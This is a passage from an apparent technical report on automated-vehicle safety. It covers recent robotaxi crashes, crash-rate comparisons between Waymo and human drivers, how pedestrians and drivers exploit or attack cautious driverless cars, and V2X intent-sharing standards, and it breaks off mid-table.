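On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The child got out of the fifth and ran or walked quickly between it and the large SUV in front, into the path of the Waymo car, which was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph school zone. The car braked but struck her with its front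 right corner, causing minor injuries.

A prediction model had nothing to forecast until she appeared, so the car could reduce the risk only by slowing down in advance. Using the braking figures from the European cut-in rule, a car needs about 6.7 metres to stop from 17 mph and 2.8 metres from 10 mph. If she came into view five metres ahead, a car travelling at 17 mph would hit her at about 10 mph, while a car travelling at 10 mph would stop in time.

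*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened NHTSA's investigation into whether the car was cautious enough. The crash happened at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, about 12 metres after the car had left a 15 mph zone. Waymo argued from its model of an attentive human driver that a person would have hit the child at a higher speed. But that comparison gives the human the same approach speed as the car, when a careful parent on that street might have been driving at 10 mph, so it doesn't show whether the car was cautious enough.

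The European approval rule for hidden pedestrians would not have settled the question either, because the rule covers only people crossing at a brisk walk or slower, and she was hurrying.

### Which tests would have caught them

The table groups the cases by what went wrong and gives an estimate of whether each kind of test would have exposed the fault beforehand. The estimates assume a competent team that didn't know which crash was coming. Hindsight makes all of them too optimistic, because the right scenario is easy to write after the crash.

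| Case | What went wrong | Prediction test on recordings | Simulation | Approval scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talos and Skynet, 2007 | Wrong motion model | No, there was no forecast to score | Yes, with slow vehicles | Yes, with a vehicle that pulls away slowly |
| Google and the bus, 2016 | Wrong intention | Only if scored by vehicle type | Only if bus drivers can refuse to yield | Yes, with a bus that keeps its speed |
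| Uber in Tempe, 2018 | Wrong motion model | Yes, with people crossing mid-block | Only if it includes sensor errors | Yes |
| Cruise left turn, 2022 | Wrong intention, then a reaction that made things worse | Unlikely | Only with drivers who break lane rules | Unlikely |
| Cruise and the articulated bus, 2023 | Wrong motion model | Unlikely | Only if the bus bends and hides its front | Only with an articulated bus |
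| Waymo and the towed pickup, 2023 | Wrong motion model | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Zoox and the motorcycles, 2024 | Reaction that made things worse | Unlikely | Only if riders react late | Only with a test for false alarms |
| Zoox in Las Vegas, 2025 | Wrong intention | Only if probabilities count | Yes, with a car that creeps and stops | Yes, at more than 40 mph |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Social rule not recognised | Unlikely | Yes, if the run is long enough | Yes, if the test is long enough |
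| Waymo in Austin, January 2026 | Social rule not recognised, by a remote assistant | No | No | Only if the assistant takes part |
| Waymo in Santa Monica, 2026 | Hidden road user | No | Yes, with a child behind the queue | Only partly |

Scripted tests look more useful here than the earlier discussion of left turns suggests. In several of these cases the other party did something simple that didn't depend on the automated vehicle. The bus kept going, Herzberg walked across an empty road, and the school buses stood still. A dummy on a moving platform could reproduce most of that. Testers would have needed to think of the situations, but could have tested them without a good model of how people react.

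The Cruise left turn is the clearest exception. Testers would have found the failure only by combining an oncoming driver who speeds in a restricted lane and leaves it at the last moment with a braking feature that normally helps. A simulator could produce thousands of such drivers, but we still wouldn't know how often they occur on real roads.

### What the reports leave out

Companies write their own recall reports, so they can choose how to frame a crash. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), Cruise calls the crash a "singular, exceptional event", says that it is filing in deference to NHTSA, and concludes that the updated software would have avoided the collision. The field for the cause is blank in the version that NHTSA published. Cruise may be right about the update, but the filing contains no simulation results that would let others check.

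NHTSA can demand more during an investigation. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter about the school buses, NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each incident from at least 30 seconds beforehand, with matching drawings of the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. It also asked for any video of remote assistants at work and the number of times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus. None of this appears in Waymo's recall report. The predicted paths would show whether the software expected the bus to move, and the number of encounters would make it possible to calculate a failure rate.

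A company has to recognise a problem before it can report one, and near misses are easy to overlook. Zoox began looking at lane crossings after one of its robotaxis made a wide right turn in August 2025 and stopped in front of an oncoming lane. By early December it had found 62 unnecessary crossings in its own records, according to its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). One cause was a clumsy attempt to avoid blocking cross traffic, similar to the courtesy that went wrong at Waymo. None of the 62 crossings ended in a collision, so Zoox had no duty to file a crash report for them.

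Many school buses carry cameras that photograph passing cars, so the districts had their own count to compare with the company's. Most junctions have nothing similar. If an automated car turns left too early and the oncoming driver brakes in time, the only detailed record is normally in the car's own logs, and the company decides whether anyone looks at it.

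## Crash rates of driverless fleets

Crash reports can show how a vehicle misread someone, but not how often such mistakes end in a crash. To measure that, researchers divide a fleet's crashes by the distance it drove and compare this rate with that of human drivers in the same places. Waymo is the only American operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so most of the evidence concerns its cars.

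*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) covers the 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by January 2025. Waymo's rates of crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deployed, and crashes with a serious injury or death were all significantly below the human benchmarks. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where the injury crash rate was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

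Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. The crash counts in the table are calculated from the differences and percentages on that page.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

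With only three serious crashes, an exact Poisson interval (the usual choice for rare events) runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because its cars haven't driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

### Building the human benchmark

The benchmark uses police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. The researchers include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a fleet's own rate counts each of its vehicles that crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. A fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would therefore appear to crash almost 80% more often if the benchmark counted crashes.

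The next step is to adjust the human benchmark for location. Suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles in a city's dense centre and twice per million in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their citywide average is three crashes per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of five, the rate human drivers would have with the same mix of driving. Waymo makes this adjustment over many small areas.

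Waymo also raises the injury benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to it falls from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not apply this correction to the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks.

The human benchmark also explains most of the variation between cities in Waymo's reduction in injury crashes. Waymo's injury crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, although Waymo's own rates in the two cities are fairly close.

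### The order that supplies the crashes

The Waymo crash data come from reports that companies must file under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The order covers certain crashes in which an ADS was active in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA designed it mainly to find defects, and companies don't have to report how far their vehicles drive.

An amendment to NHTSA's crash-reporting order, which took effect on 16 June 2025 according to a filing by the Department of Transportation, raised the threshold for reporting minor damage. Before then, even a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park had to be reported. Total crash counts from before and after that date are therefore not comparable, though crashes with injuries or airbag deployments remain reportable. The amendment also removed the zip code from the form, which made crashes harder to match to local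 benchmarks until NHTSA restored it that September. For driver-assistance systems that a human supervises, the order no longer covers crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed, a change that Consumer Reports criticised.

In 2026 NHTSA proposed extending and modifying its crash-reporting order and took comments until 25 June, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had already commented in April that the order is the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation.

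Researchers can also misread the reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car while Cruise entered a remote operator, so selecting only "None" returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Towing is also a poor measure of severity. In 791 crashes a tow truck took away only the automated vehicle, and in 159 it took the other one, because companies collect cars that can't resume driving themselves, however slight the damage.

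### Counts by people outside the company

In *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of each crash and, for comparability, kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*, they began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates and crashes that didn't qualify, they had 736 left and judged 159 of them reportable or possibly reportable. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven almost 50 million miles.

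The crash rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities and years. This reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82%, but it covers less serious crashes and an earlier period.

IIHS still depended on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies for the crash descriptions, which can be misleading. Jang used a large language model to classify crashes from the same kind of text. According to the contact data, the automated vehicle hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Some descriptions also omitted an airbag deployment or police involvement that the company had recorded elsewhere on the form. If the IIHS researchers missed a third of the reportable crashes for such reasons, Waymo's true rate would be 1.92 per million miles, still less than half the human rate.

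Results varied between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, based on only about 555,000 miles. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent standards for which crashes are reportable to the police. If people there report fewer minor crashes than elsewhere, the human rate looks too low. Waymo's injury benchmark may have a similar problem, because it applies one national estimate of underreporting to every city.

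Insurance claims provide a way to compare crash rates without relying on police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, which covered 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

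Crash rates from one driverless fleet don't carry over to others. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared early driverless operations in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Per mile, Waymo's vehicles crashed less often than the human drivers, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often. The distances were small, about one million miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise.

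Streetsblog USA argues that average human driving is too low a standard, a concern that Ciuffo and colleagues also raised. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive that way. If, for illustration, impaired and distracted driving made up a tenth of human miles and caused half the injury crashes, attentive, sober drivers would crash at 56% of the average rate. Waymo's rate, at 18% of the average, would be about a third of theirs.

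A car without passengers has fewer people to injure. Jang found nobody on board in 52% of driverless crashes, and calculated that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between automated and human crashes. Empty cars can't explain most of Waymo's lower crash rate, though, because the airbag figures show the same 82% reduction, and Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

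### Junctions, pedestrians and cars from behind

Waymo's breakdown of crashes by type gives some idea of how its cars deal with other road users. The table covers crashes with a reported injury. The last column gives an exact Poisson interval, calculated as if the human benchmark had no uncertainty.

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
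| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| One vehicle behind another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

Waymo's crash rate at intersections is too low to be explained only by its cars making fewer mistakes. A collision between two cars counts twice in the benchmark, once for each car, and usually one driver made the main mistake. A car that never made mistakes, but reacted to other people's as an average driver does, would therefore have about half the benchmark's crash rate. Waymo's rate is 4% of the benchmark, so its cars must also be avoiding most of the crashes that other drivers would cause, or encountering fewer dangerous situations.

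Jang's study, which covers every company that files reports, found a difference in the same direction for turns across oncoming traffic. It compares the mix of crashes, so it doesn't need mileage. The share of driverless crashes that were turn-across-path crashes was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human crashes, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash. The language model assigned these crash types, and the federal form doesn't record enough to check them. Unless the model also mislabelled other crashes as turns, it would have had to miss more than half of the real turn-across-path crashes to produce the difference by mistake. A cruder check, which counted every crash involving a left turn or U-turn, didn't confirm the difference in every version of the comparison.

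Neither method counts unprotected left turns. If Waymo's cars made half as many of these turns per mile as human drivers and handled each one equally well, they would have half as many of these crashes per mile. Route choice could explain part of the 96% reduction, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Cruise published its number of driverless left turns in its recall report, and a similar count from Waymo would let researchers calculate its crash rate per turn.

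Rear-end crashes show the smallest improvement in the table. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The newer injury figures suggest an even smaller difference in how often they are hit. In Jang's data, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, while human drivers did both equally often. If that ratio holds for Waymo's 88 rear-end crashes, other drivers hit its cars in about 79 of them, compared with about 85 for human drivers, which is half of the benchmark's 169. The same calculation with the airbag figures gives about 30 for Waymo and 28 or 29 for human drivers.

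By this estimate, people rear-end Waymo cars about as often as they rear-end other cars, at least in the more serious crashes. The car has little control over the driver behind, but it chooses when to brake and where to stop. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved an injury or an airbag deployment. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers, and Waymo's own mistakes were almost always excessive caution, such as stopping on a freeway. Jang also found that automated vehicles were often stationary when they collided. In same-direction sideswipes, 65% of the automated vehicles were stationary, compared with 6% of human-driven vehicles. The crash counts don't show whether a stop was sensible or unnecessary.

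### What an average leaves out

The figures pool every software version Waymo has used, so they are weak evidence about the current one. The fleet drove about 51 million miles between March and June 2026, or almost four million a week. If a faulty release doubled the rate of injury crashes for two weeks, it would cause about five extra crashes and lower the overall reduction from 82.1% to 81.6%. A fault that caused no collisions, such as driving past a stopped school bus, wouldn't change the figures.

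Waymo's injury crash rates in two newer cities, Austin (0.52 per million miles) and Atlanta (0.81), are encouragingly similar to those in the cities where it started. But its current cities have little snow, and its crash rate in a new city can be measured only after the cars have driven there. Serious crash rates take the longest to assess. Waymo reports no serious crashes in Atlanta over 8.6 million miles, but average human drivers would also have had none over that distance about one time in seven.

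A low crash rate also doesn't show why encounters go well, because crash data don't distinguish a car that left a large gap from one that relied on the oncoming driver to brake. Hawkins, a transport journalist, reported that safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. For example, a crash count omits a car that blocks an ambulance without touching anything.

The rates can also go out of date if people change how they treat the cars. Researchers could check for this by comparing crash types from quarter to quarter, since Waymo publishes the report number of every crash it counts.

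## How people behave around vehicles they know to be automated

Waymo's crash rates come from a period when people were still getting used to its cars. If pedestrians learn to step out in front of robotaxis, or drivers learn to cut in closer, forecasts and simulated traffic based on earlier recordings will underestimate how boldly people act.

### The crosswalk game

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, by Adam Millard-Ball (online 2016, print 2018), is the best-known argument that pedestrians will take advantage of automated cars. It treats a pedestrian and a car at a crosswalk as players of chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians today usually give way even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car is neither, so Millard-Ball argues that people can cross "with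 impunity" as long as the car has room to brake.

Simple payoffs show how much depends on the chance that the car doesn't stop. Suppose that stepping out now saves the pedestrian 10 seconds, and that being hit is as bad as losing 10 million seconds, or about four months. If $q$ is the chance that the car doesn't stop, stepping out is worth

$$(1-q)\times 10 \;-\; q \times 10{,}000{,}000$$

seconds, and waiting is worth nothing.

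| Chance that the car doesn't stop | Value of stepping out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | −990 seconds | Wait |
| 1 in 100,000 | −90 seconds | Wait |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 0 | Either |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | +9 seconds | Step out |
| None | +10 seconds | Step out |

A pedestrian who is sure that a car will stop always steps out. One who can't tell automated cars from others has to go by the average risk across all cars. If human drivers fail to stop once in 10,000 times and automated cars always stop, waiting remains the better choice until people drive fewer than one car in a hundred. But robotaxis carry conspicuous sensors, so pedestrians can already treat them differently from other cars.

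The chance of being hit also depends on distance. A car travelling at 40 km/h needs more than 10 metres to stop, even braking at 6 m/s², so it will hit someone who steps out closer than that, however cautious its software is.

If everyone steps out, the car has to stop at every crosswalk. The robot in the dining hall froze because it predicted that nobody would make room, whereas the car freezes because people have learned that they don't need to. Millard-Ball, quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, compares the ride to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes the three futures he considers: cars might largely disappear from city centres, cities might fence off the roads and fine jaywalkers, or people might go on driving themselves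 because it is faster.

In theory, a car could restore the threat of a collision by occasionally not stopping, which in the example would have to happen about once in a million encounters. But if some people stepped out anyway, a fleet that met a million of them a year would deliberately hit about one, and no maker could defend that in a safety case.

### Playing it with a real vehicle

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a version of the game of chicken in which the threat is much milder. In their model, the pedestrian and the vehicle approach a crossing point in small steps, and at each step both choose to move fast or slow. The best strategy for both is to become more likely to yield as they get closer, without ever being certain to.

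Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed 20 times in front of a small one-seat vehicle that followed this strategy. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the volunteers had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to match. A passenger held down a switch and could stop the vehicle by letting go.

The pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts. That figure is a poor guide to behaviour on an ordinary street, because the experimenter kept the contests even by starting the vehicle closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss. A more informative result is that the model fitted the volunteers' behaviour best when it treated a collision as no worse than losing three seconds. Someone who saw collisions that way would accept a 25% risk of one to save a single second, which people don't do in front of real traffic.

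Soni and Fox suggest that the volunteers knew the slow vehicle couldn't hurt them and that the passenger would intervene. The three seconds may also partly measure people's discomfort at having the vehicle too close. If so, a car could discourage people by coming uncomfortably close, without threatening to hit them.

The passenger had to make three emergency stops. The volunteers who caused them said they had been deliberately testing the passenger, and would have been less aggressive without a passenger there to stop the vehicle. Millard-Ball's game predicts this behaviour from people who are sure the vehicle will stop. But most of the volunteers never forced a stop, although all had read the same instructions.

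### Disguised drivers and questionnaires

Before driverless cars were available, researchers began to study how people behave around them on real streets by hiding the driver. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues disguised a driver as an empty car seat and added fake sensors to a Volkswagen. They drove it to a crosswalk at a car park exit and around a traffic circle on the Stanford campus, and filmed 67 people who encountered it. Of the 30 they interviewed, 26 believed the car was driving itself.

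Nearly everyone crossed as usual. Two people walked around the car to avoid passing in front of it, both on a day when the driver had been told to stop late and then briefly start again. One person whom the car had crept toward said they would have been angrier with a human driver.

The experiment was better at detecting reluctance to cross in front of the car than attempts to exploit it. Cars leaving that car park had to stop for pedestrians anyway, so someone who trusted the car completely would have crossed just like someone who treated it as an ordinary car. The researchers also didn't film people meeting the same car with a visible driver. Later hidden-driver studies had conflicting results. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) cites one in which people felt less comfortable crossing in front of the car, and another in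 which they crossed as they would in front of any other. It adds that such studies keep the cars slow for safety, which limits what researchers can learn from them.

Questionnaires give clearer evidence that people are bolder around automated vehicles. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a survey in which 493 people in Australia reported a stronger intention to make risky crossings in front of automated vehicles than in front of human-driven ones. But respondents faced no danger when answering, so their stated intentions may not match what they would do on the road.

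Experiments with drivers suggest a reason for the conflicting results. *In the driver's mind*, the overtaking study described earlier, found that people overtook in the same way whether the oncoming car was automated or human-driven. Earlier studies had found that drivers accepted shorter gaps in front of automated cars at junctions without signals. Studies that, like this one, gave participants no information about how the automated car would behave found no significant difference. The paper suggests that preconceptions about automated cars may explain the pattern, but leaves testing this to future work.

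If that is right, people's behaviour depends less on knowing that a car is automated than on believing that it will give way. Participants who meet an unfamiliar car in a simulator have no experience on which to base that belief, but residents of San Francisco meet Waymo's cars every day. A simulator study that finds no effect therefore can't rule out a change in how people behave in the city.

### Cutting in front of a Waymo

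Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset to compare the gaps human drivers accept when cutting in front of automated and human-driven cars. They found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of other human-driven cars nearby.

| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human-driven car |
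|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

Drivers cutting in left about two metres less in front of the Waymo car, but the shortest gaps were rarer there. The researchers see the higher speeds as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo car to make room. But in 91% of the cut-ins in front of it, the gap was not closing at the moment of entry, since the other car was usually faster. A car that enters 7.6 metres ahead and is 6.9 km/h faster, the median difference, is more than 11 metres ahead two seconds later. Such a cut-in may be less dangerous than one that leaves a longer gap in front of a car that is catching up.

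The comparison also leaves out the gaps that drivers refused, so it can't show how willing they were to accept a gap of a given length. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference may be due to the Waymo car leaving more space ahead. The dataset dates from 2021, when other drivers in San Francisco would have seen a person at the wheel of a Waymo car, so it can't show how they treat one with no one in the driver's seat.

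The single cut-in that the researchers replay in detail may be the most useful part for planners. The other car entered 7.6 metres ahead and then braked, shrinking the gap to 5 metres and the time to collision to 1.1 seconds before the Waymo car recovered. The European cut-in formula leaves out this manoeuvre.

The researchers recommend that automated cars keep at least two metres more space beside an occupied lane. The extra space would give the car more time when another vehicle cuts in, but larger gaps may also attract more cut-ins.

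### Cars that push back

Waymo has made its cars more assertive, which should make people less sure that the cars will stop. William Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor, saw one creep forward at a crossing before the pedestrian had reached the other side, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. Waymo said it wants its cars to be assertive so that they blend in and are more predictable.

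Some people have criticised the change. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a San Francisco resident who makes rolling stops herself said she didn't entirely trust the cars to judge the risk. A police sergeant in nearby San Bruno described watching one make a U-turn at a sign that forbade it. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars in a week that didn't stop for him at a marked crosswalk. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. In Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, he calls it "classic Silicon Valley hubris" to put that prediction above a law designed to protect him.

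Such a prediction can cause the outcome it predicts. Fowler would step onto the crosswalk and wait to see whether the car was going to stop. A prediction model may classify a person who pauses like this as intending to wait. The car then drives on, the person stays put, and the recorded behaviour matches the prediction. The model's error score improves even though the pedestrian wanted to cross and had the right to.

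In the crosswalk game, a few such encounters raise the pedestrian's estimate of $q$ without anyone being hit. The car regains the advantage that Millard-Ball expected it to lose, and pedestrians who are entitled to go first wait at the kerb instead. Crash rates won't reflect this harm, because the waiting pedestrians aren't hit.

### Cones, crowds and fire

Some people go beyond claiming priority and stop the cars on purpose. In 2023, activists in San Francisco began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis. Cuthbertson's *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* explains that the software treats the cone as a construction hazard it cannot pass, so the car stays where it is. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo bullying is suddenly a trend. Can the company stop it?* (2024) describes people cutting the cars off at stop signs and standing in front of them as a joke.

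Stopping is the usual minimal risk condition, and these tricks work because the car stops so readily. That response is sensible when a sensor is faulty, but much less so when a person is attacking the car. In January 2026 a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo with three people inside and shouted at them for "giving money to a robot". Support staff told the passengers to stay in the car and had no way to override it. After six minutes the man moved far enough away for the car to drive off, according to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026). In May, two vandals smashed the windscreen of another car in the city while its passenger sat inside for about ten minutes, according to SFist's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026).

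A human driver might have reversed or driven around the attacker, possibly injuring someone. Passengers aren't always worse off in a car that can't do this. A man whose Waymo was surrounded in Los Angeles by five people on e-bikes told The New York Times that he felt safer than with a human driver, who might have panicked and made him hand over his wallet.

A stationary car can also block other traffic. In July 2026 a man climbed onto a Waymo in an East Hollywood intersection and tore parts off it, stopping traffic on Sunset Boulevard until police pulled him down and arrested him, according to International Business Times' *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo*. A car that won't move towards people standing around it also can't escape a hostile crowd. During the protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, people sprayed graffiti on Waymo cars and set several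 on fire.

Crowding can do similar damage without any attack. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars in San Francisco stopped in travel lanes among the crowds at the fireworks. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that they blocked key streets and brought traffic "to a standstill". Waymo replied that its cars had successfully served the Super Bowl and World Cup matches. Pranksters could cause a smaller jam by ordering cars to the same dead-end street at the same time. Each booking would look normal, so software that checks one car's surroundings for danger would have nothing to detect until the street was full.

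### What keeps it small

The premise that other road users don't try to defeat the system is therefore not always true, but most who do try act on impulse, in public and for small stakes. The cars' cameras record them. Damaging a car is a crime, and prosecutors in California can charge vandalism as a felony if the damage is great enough. In 2024 Waymo also filed lawsuits accusing one person of slashing tyres on 19 of its cars, at a cost of nearly $22,000, and another of deliberately hitting one of its cars twice with a Tesla, at a cost of $46,000.

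A case in Denver shows where these limits are weak. Since Waymo began service there in September 2026, a man has stopped his Toyota in front of its cars, placed cones around them and thrown eggs at them, at least 30 times. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that police had photographs and video of him and had traced the Toyota to a company that leases cars to ride-hail drivers. The district attorney's office didn't believe a crime had occurred because the eggs had caused no damage, but officials were still considering the case. Waymo had to take each car out of service for cleaning, which Cuthbertson puts at $800 to $2,000 per car, or at most $60,000 for 30 cars. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* gives about $2,000 as the total so far.

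The sums are small for a company of Waymo's size, but the repetition matters for validation. A taxi driver trapped this way once would probably recognise the Toyota the next time and warn colleagues. Waymo's cars share their software, so a trick that works on one works on the rest until engineers change the software. After 30 attacks, it is also hard to call the behaviour unforeseeable. A maker seeking approval for a similar service should expect assessors to put a cone in front of the vehicle, stand someone beside it with a passenger inside, and time how long the passenger waits.

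Nobody outside Waymo can say how often people deliberately stop or attack its cars. In 2024 a company spokesperson called attacks on occupied cars "exceedingly rare" among hundreds of thousands of monthly trips, but gave no number. The federal crash-reporting order doesn't cover cases where someone merely boxes in a car, because no crash has occurred. A regulator could ask for a report of every stop that a person caused deliberately, including how long it lasted and whether anyone was in the car.

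Apart from the alleged ramming with the Tesla, few of these people seem to have wanted a collision. They relied on the car's caution. Most of the methods described so far assume that other road users want to avoid a crash, and that assumption holds fairly well here. However, the man in Denver who threw eggs needed only a parked car and some cones to keep a robotaxi from moving, and someone with worse intentions could have stopped it in the same way.

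## Vehicles that announce their intentions, and the detection of false messages

An automated vehicle would have less need to forecast an oncoming car's path if that car transmitted its plan. Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) radio lets vehicles, roadside equipment and other road users exchange short messages directly, usually over a few hundred metres. The messages can reach a vehicle even when a lorry or a bend blocks its sensors. But the vehicle has to decide which messages to believe, since some may be wrong or deliberately false.

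### From status messages to directed manoeuvres

The engineering association SAE International sorts cooperation between automated vehicles into four classes in its standard J3216, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (April 2025 edition). The table applies the classes to the left-turn example, with an automated car approaching from the other side.

| Class | What the oncoming car transmits | What the turning car can do |
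|---|---|---|
| A: status sharing | Its position, speed and heading | Forecast its path, even when it is hidden |
| B: intent sharing | The path it plans to follow | Plan around that path |
| C: agreement seeking | A reply to a request for a gap | Turn once the other car has agreed to slow |
| D: prescriptive | Its status, to a roadside controller that directs both cars | Follow the controller's instruction |

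Basic status messages reduce some uncertainty, but the other driver's next decision remains unknown. The oncoming car at 90 metres and 59 km/h arrives in 5.5 seconds if it holds its speed, but it could arrive in 4.3 seconds if its driver accelerates, or stop short if the driver brakes. An intent message narrows this to one planned arrival time. According to *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2023), the sender carries out its plan however the receiver responds, and the receiver doesn't have to accept the information.

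In practice the classes overlap. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023), a survey of the protocols, notes that many protocols also transmit the sender's preferred path so that others can make room for it. Class D is the most centralised. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a merge directed by roadside equipment and includes a procedure for testing it in simulators and on test tracks.

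Only an automated vehicle has a plan to transmit. A human driver's car can report that it is braking, but not what the driver will do next. Every class beyond A therefore requires automation on both sides, which excludes most of the road users in the earlier sections because they were people.

The standards for sharing plans are also recent. SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023) defines the American messages, in which intent sharing is optional. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, published a preparatory study, *Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024), but its specification was still a draft in January 2025. ETSI has also decided to let ordinary status messages carry the sender's planned path about once a second.

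### How much a shared plan helps

Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, measured how much sharing intentions helps cars change lanes on a simulated motorway. When another car is in the way of a lane change, the car changing lanes sends it a radio request to make room. It repeats the request every tenth of a second and gives up if it gets no reply within a second. To make room, the other car brakes at 2 m/s² for one second, which slows it by about 7 km/h.

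Before it asks, the first car has to predict that this small gap will be enough. In one version of the simulation, it assumed that nearby vehicles would keep their present speed, and in the other it had their planned paths.

| Vehicles per km in each lane | Basis of the prediction | Lane changes completed, per vehicle per hour | Lane changes abandoned, per vehicle per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Constant speed | 4.1 | 3.1 |
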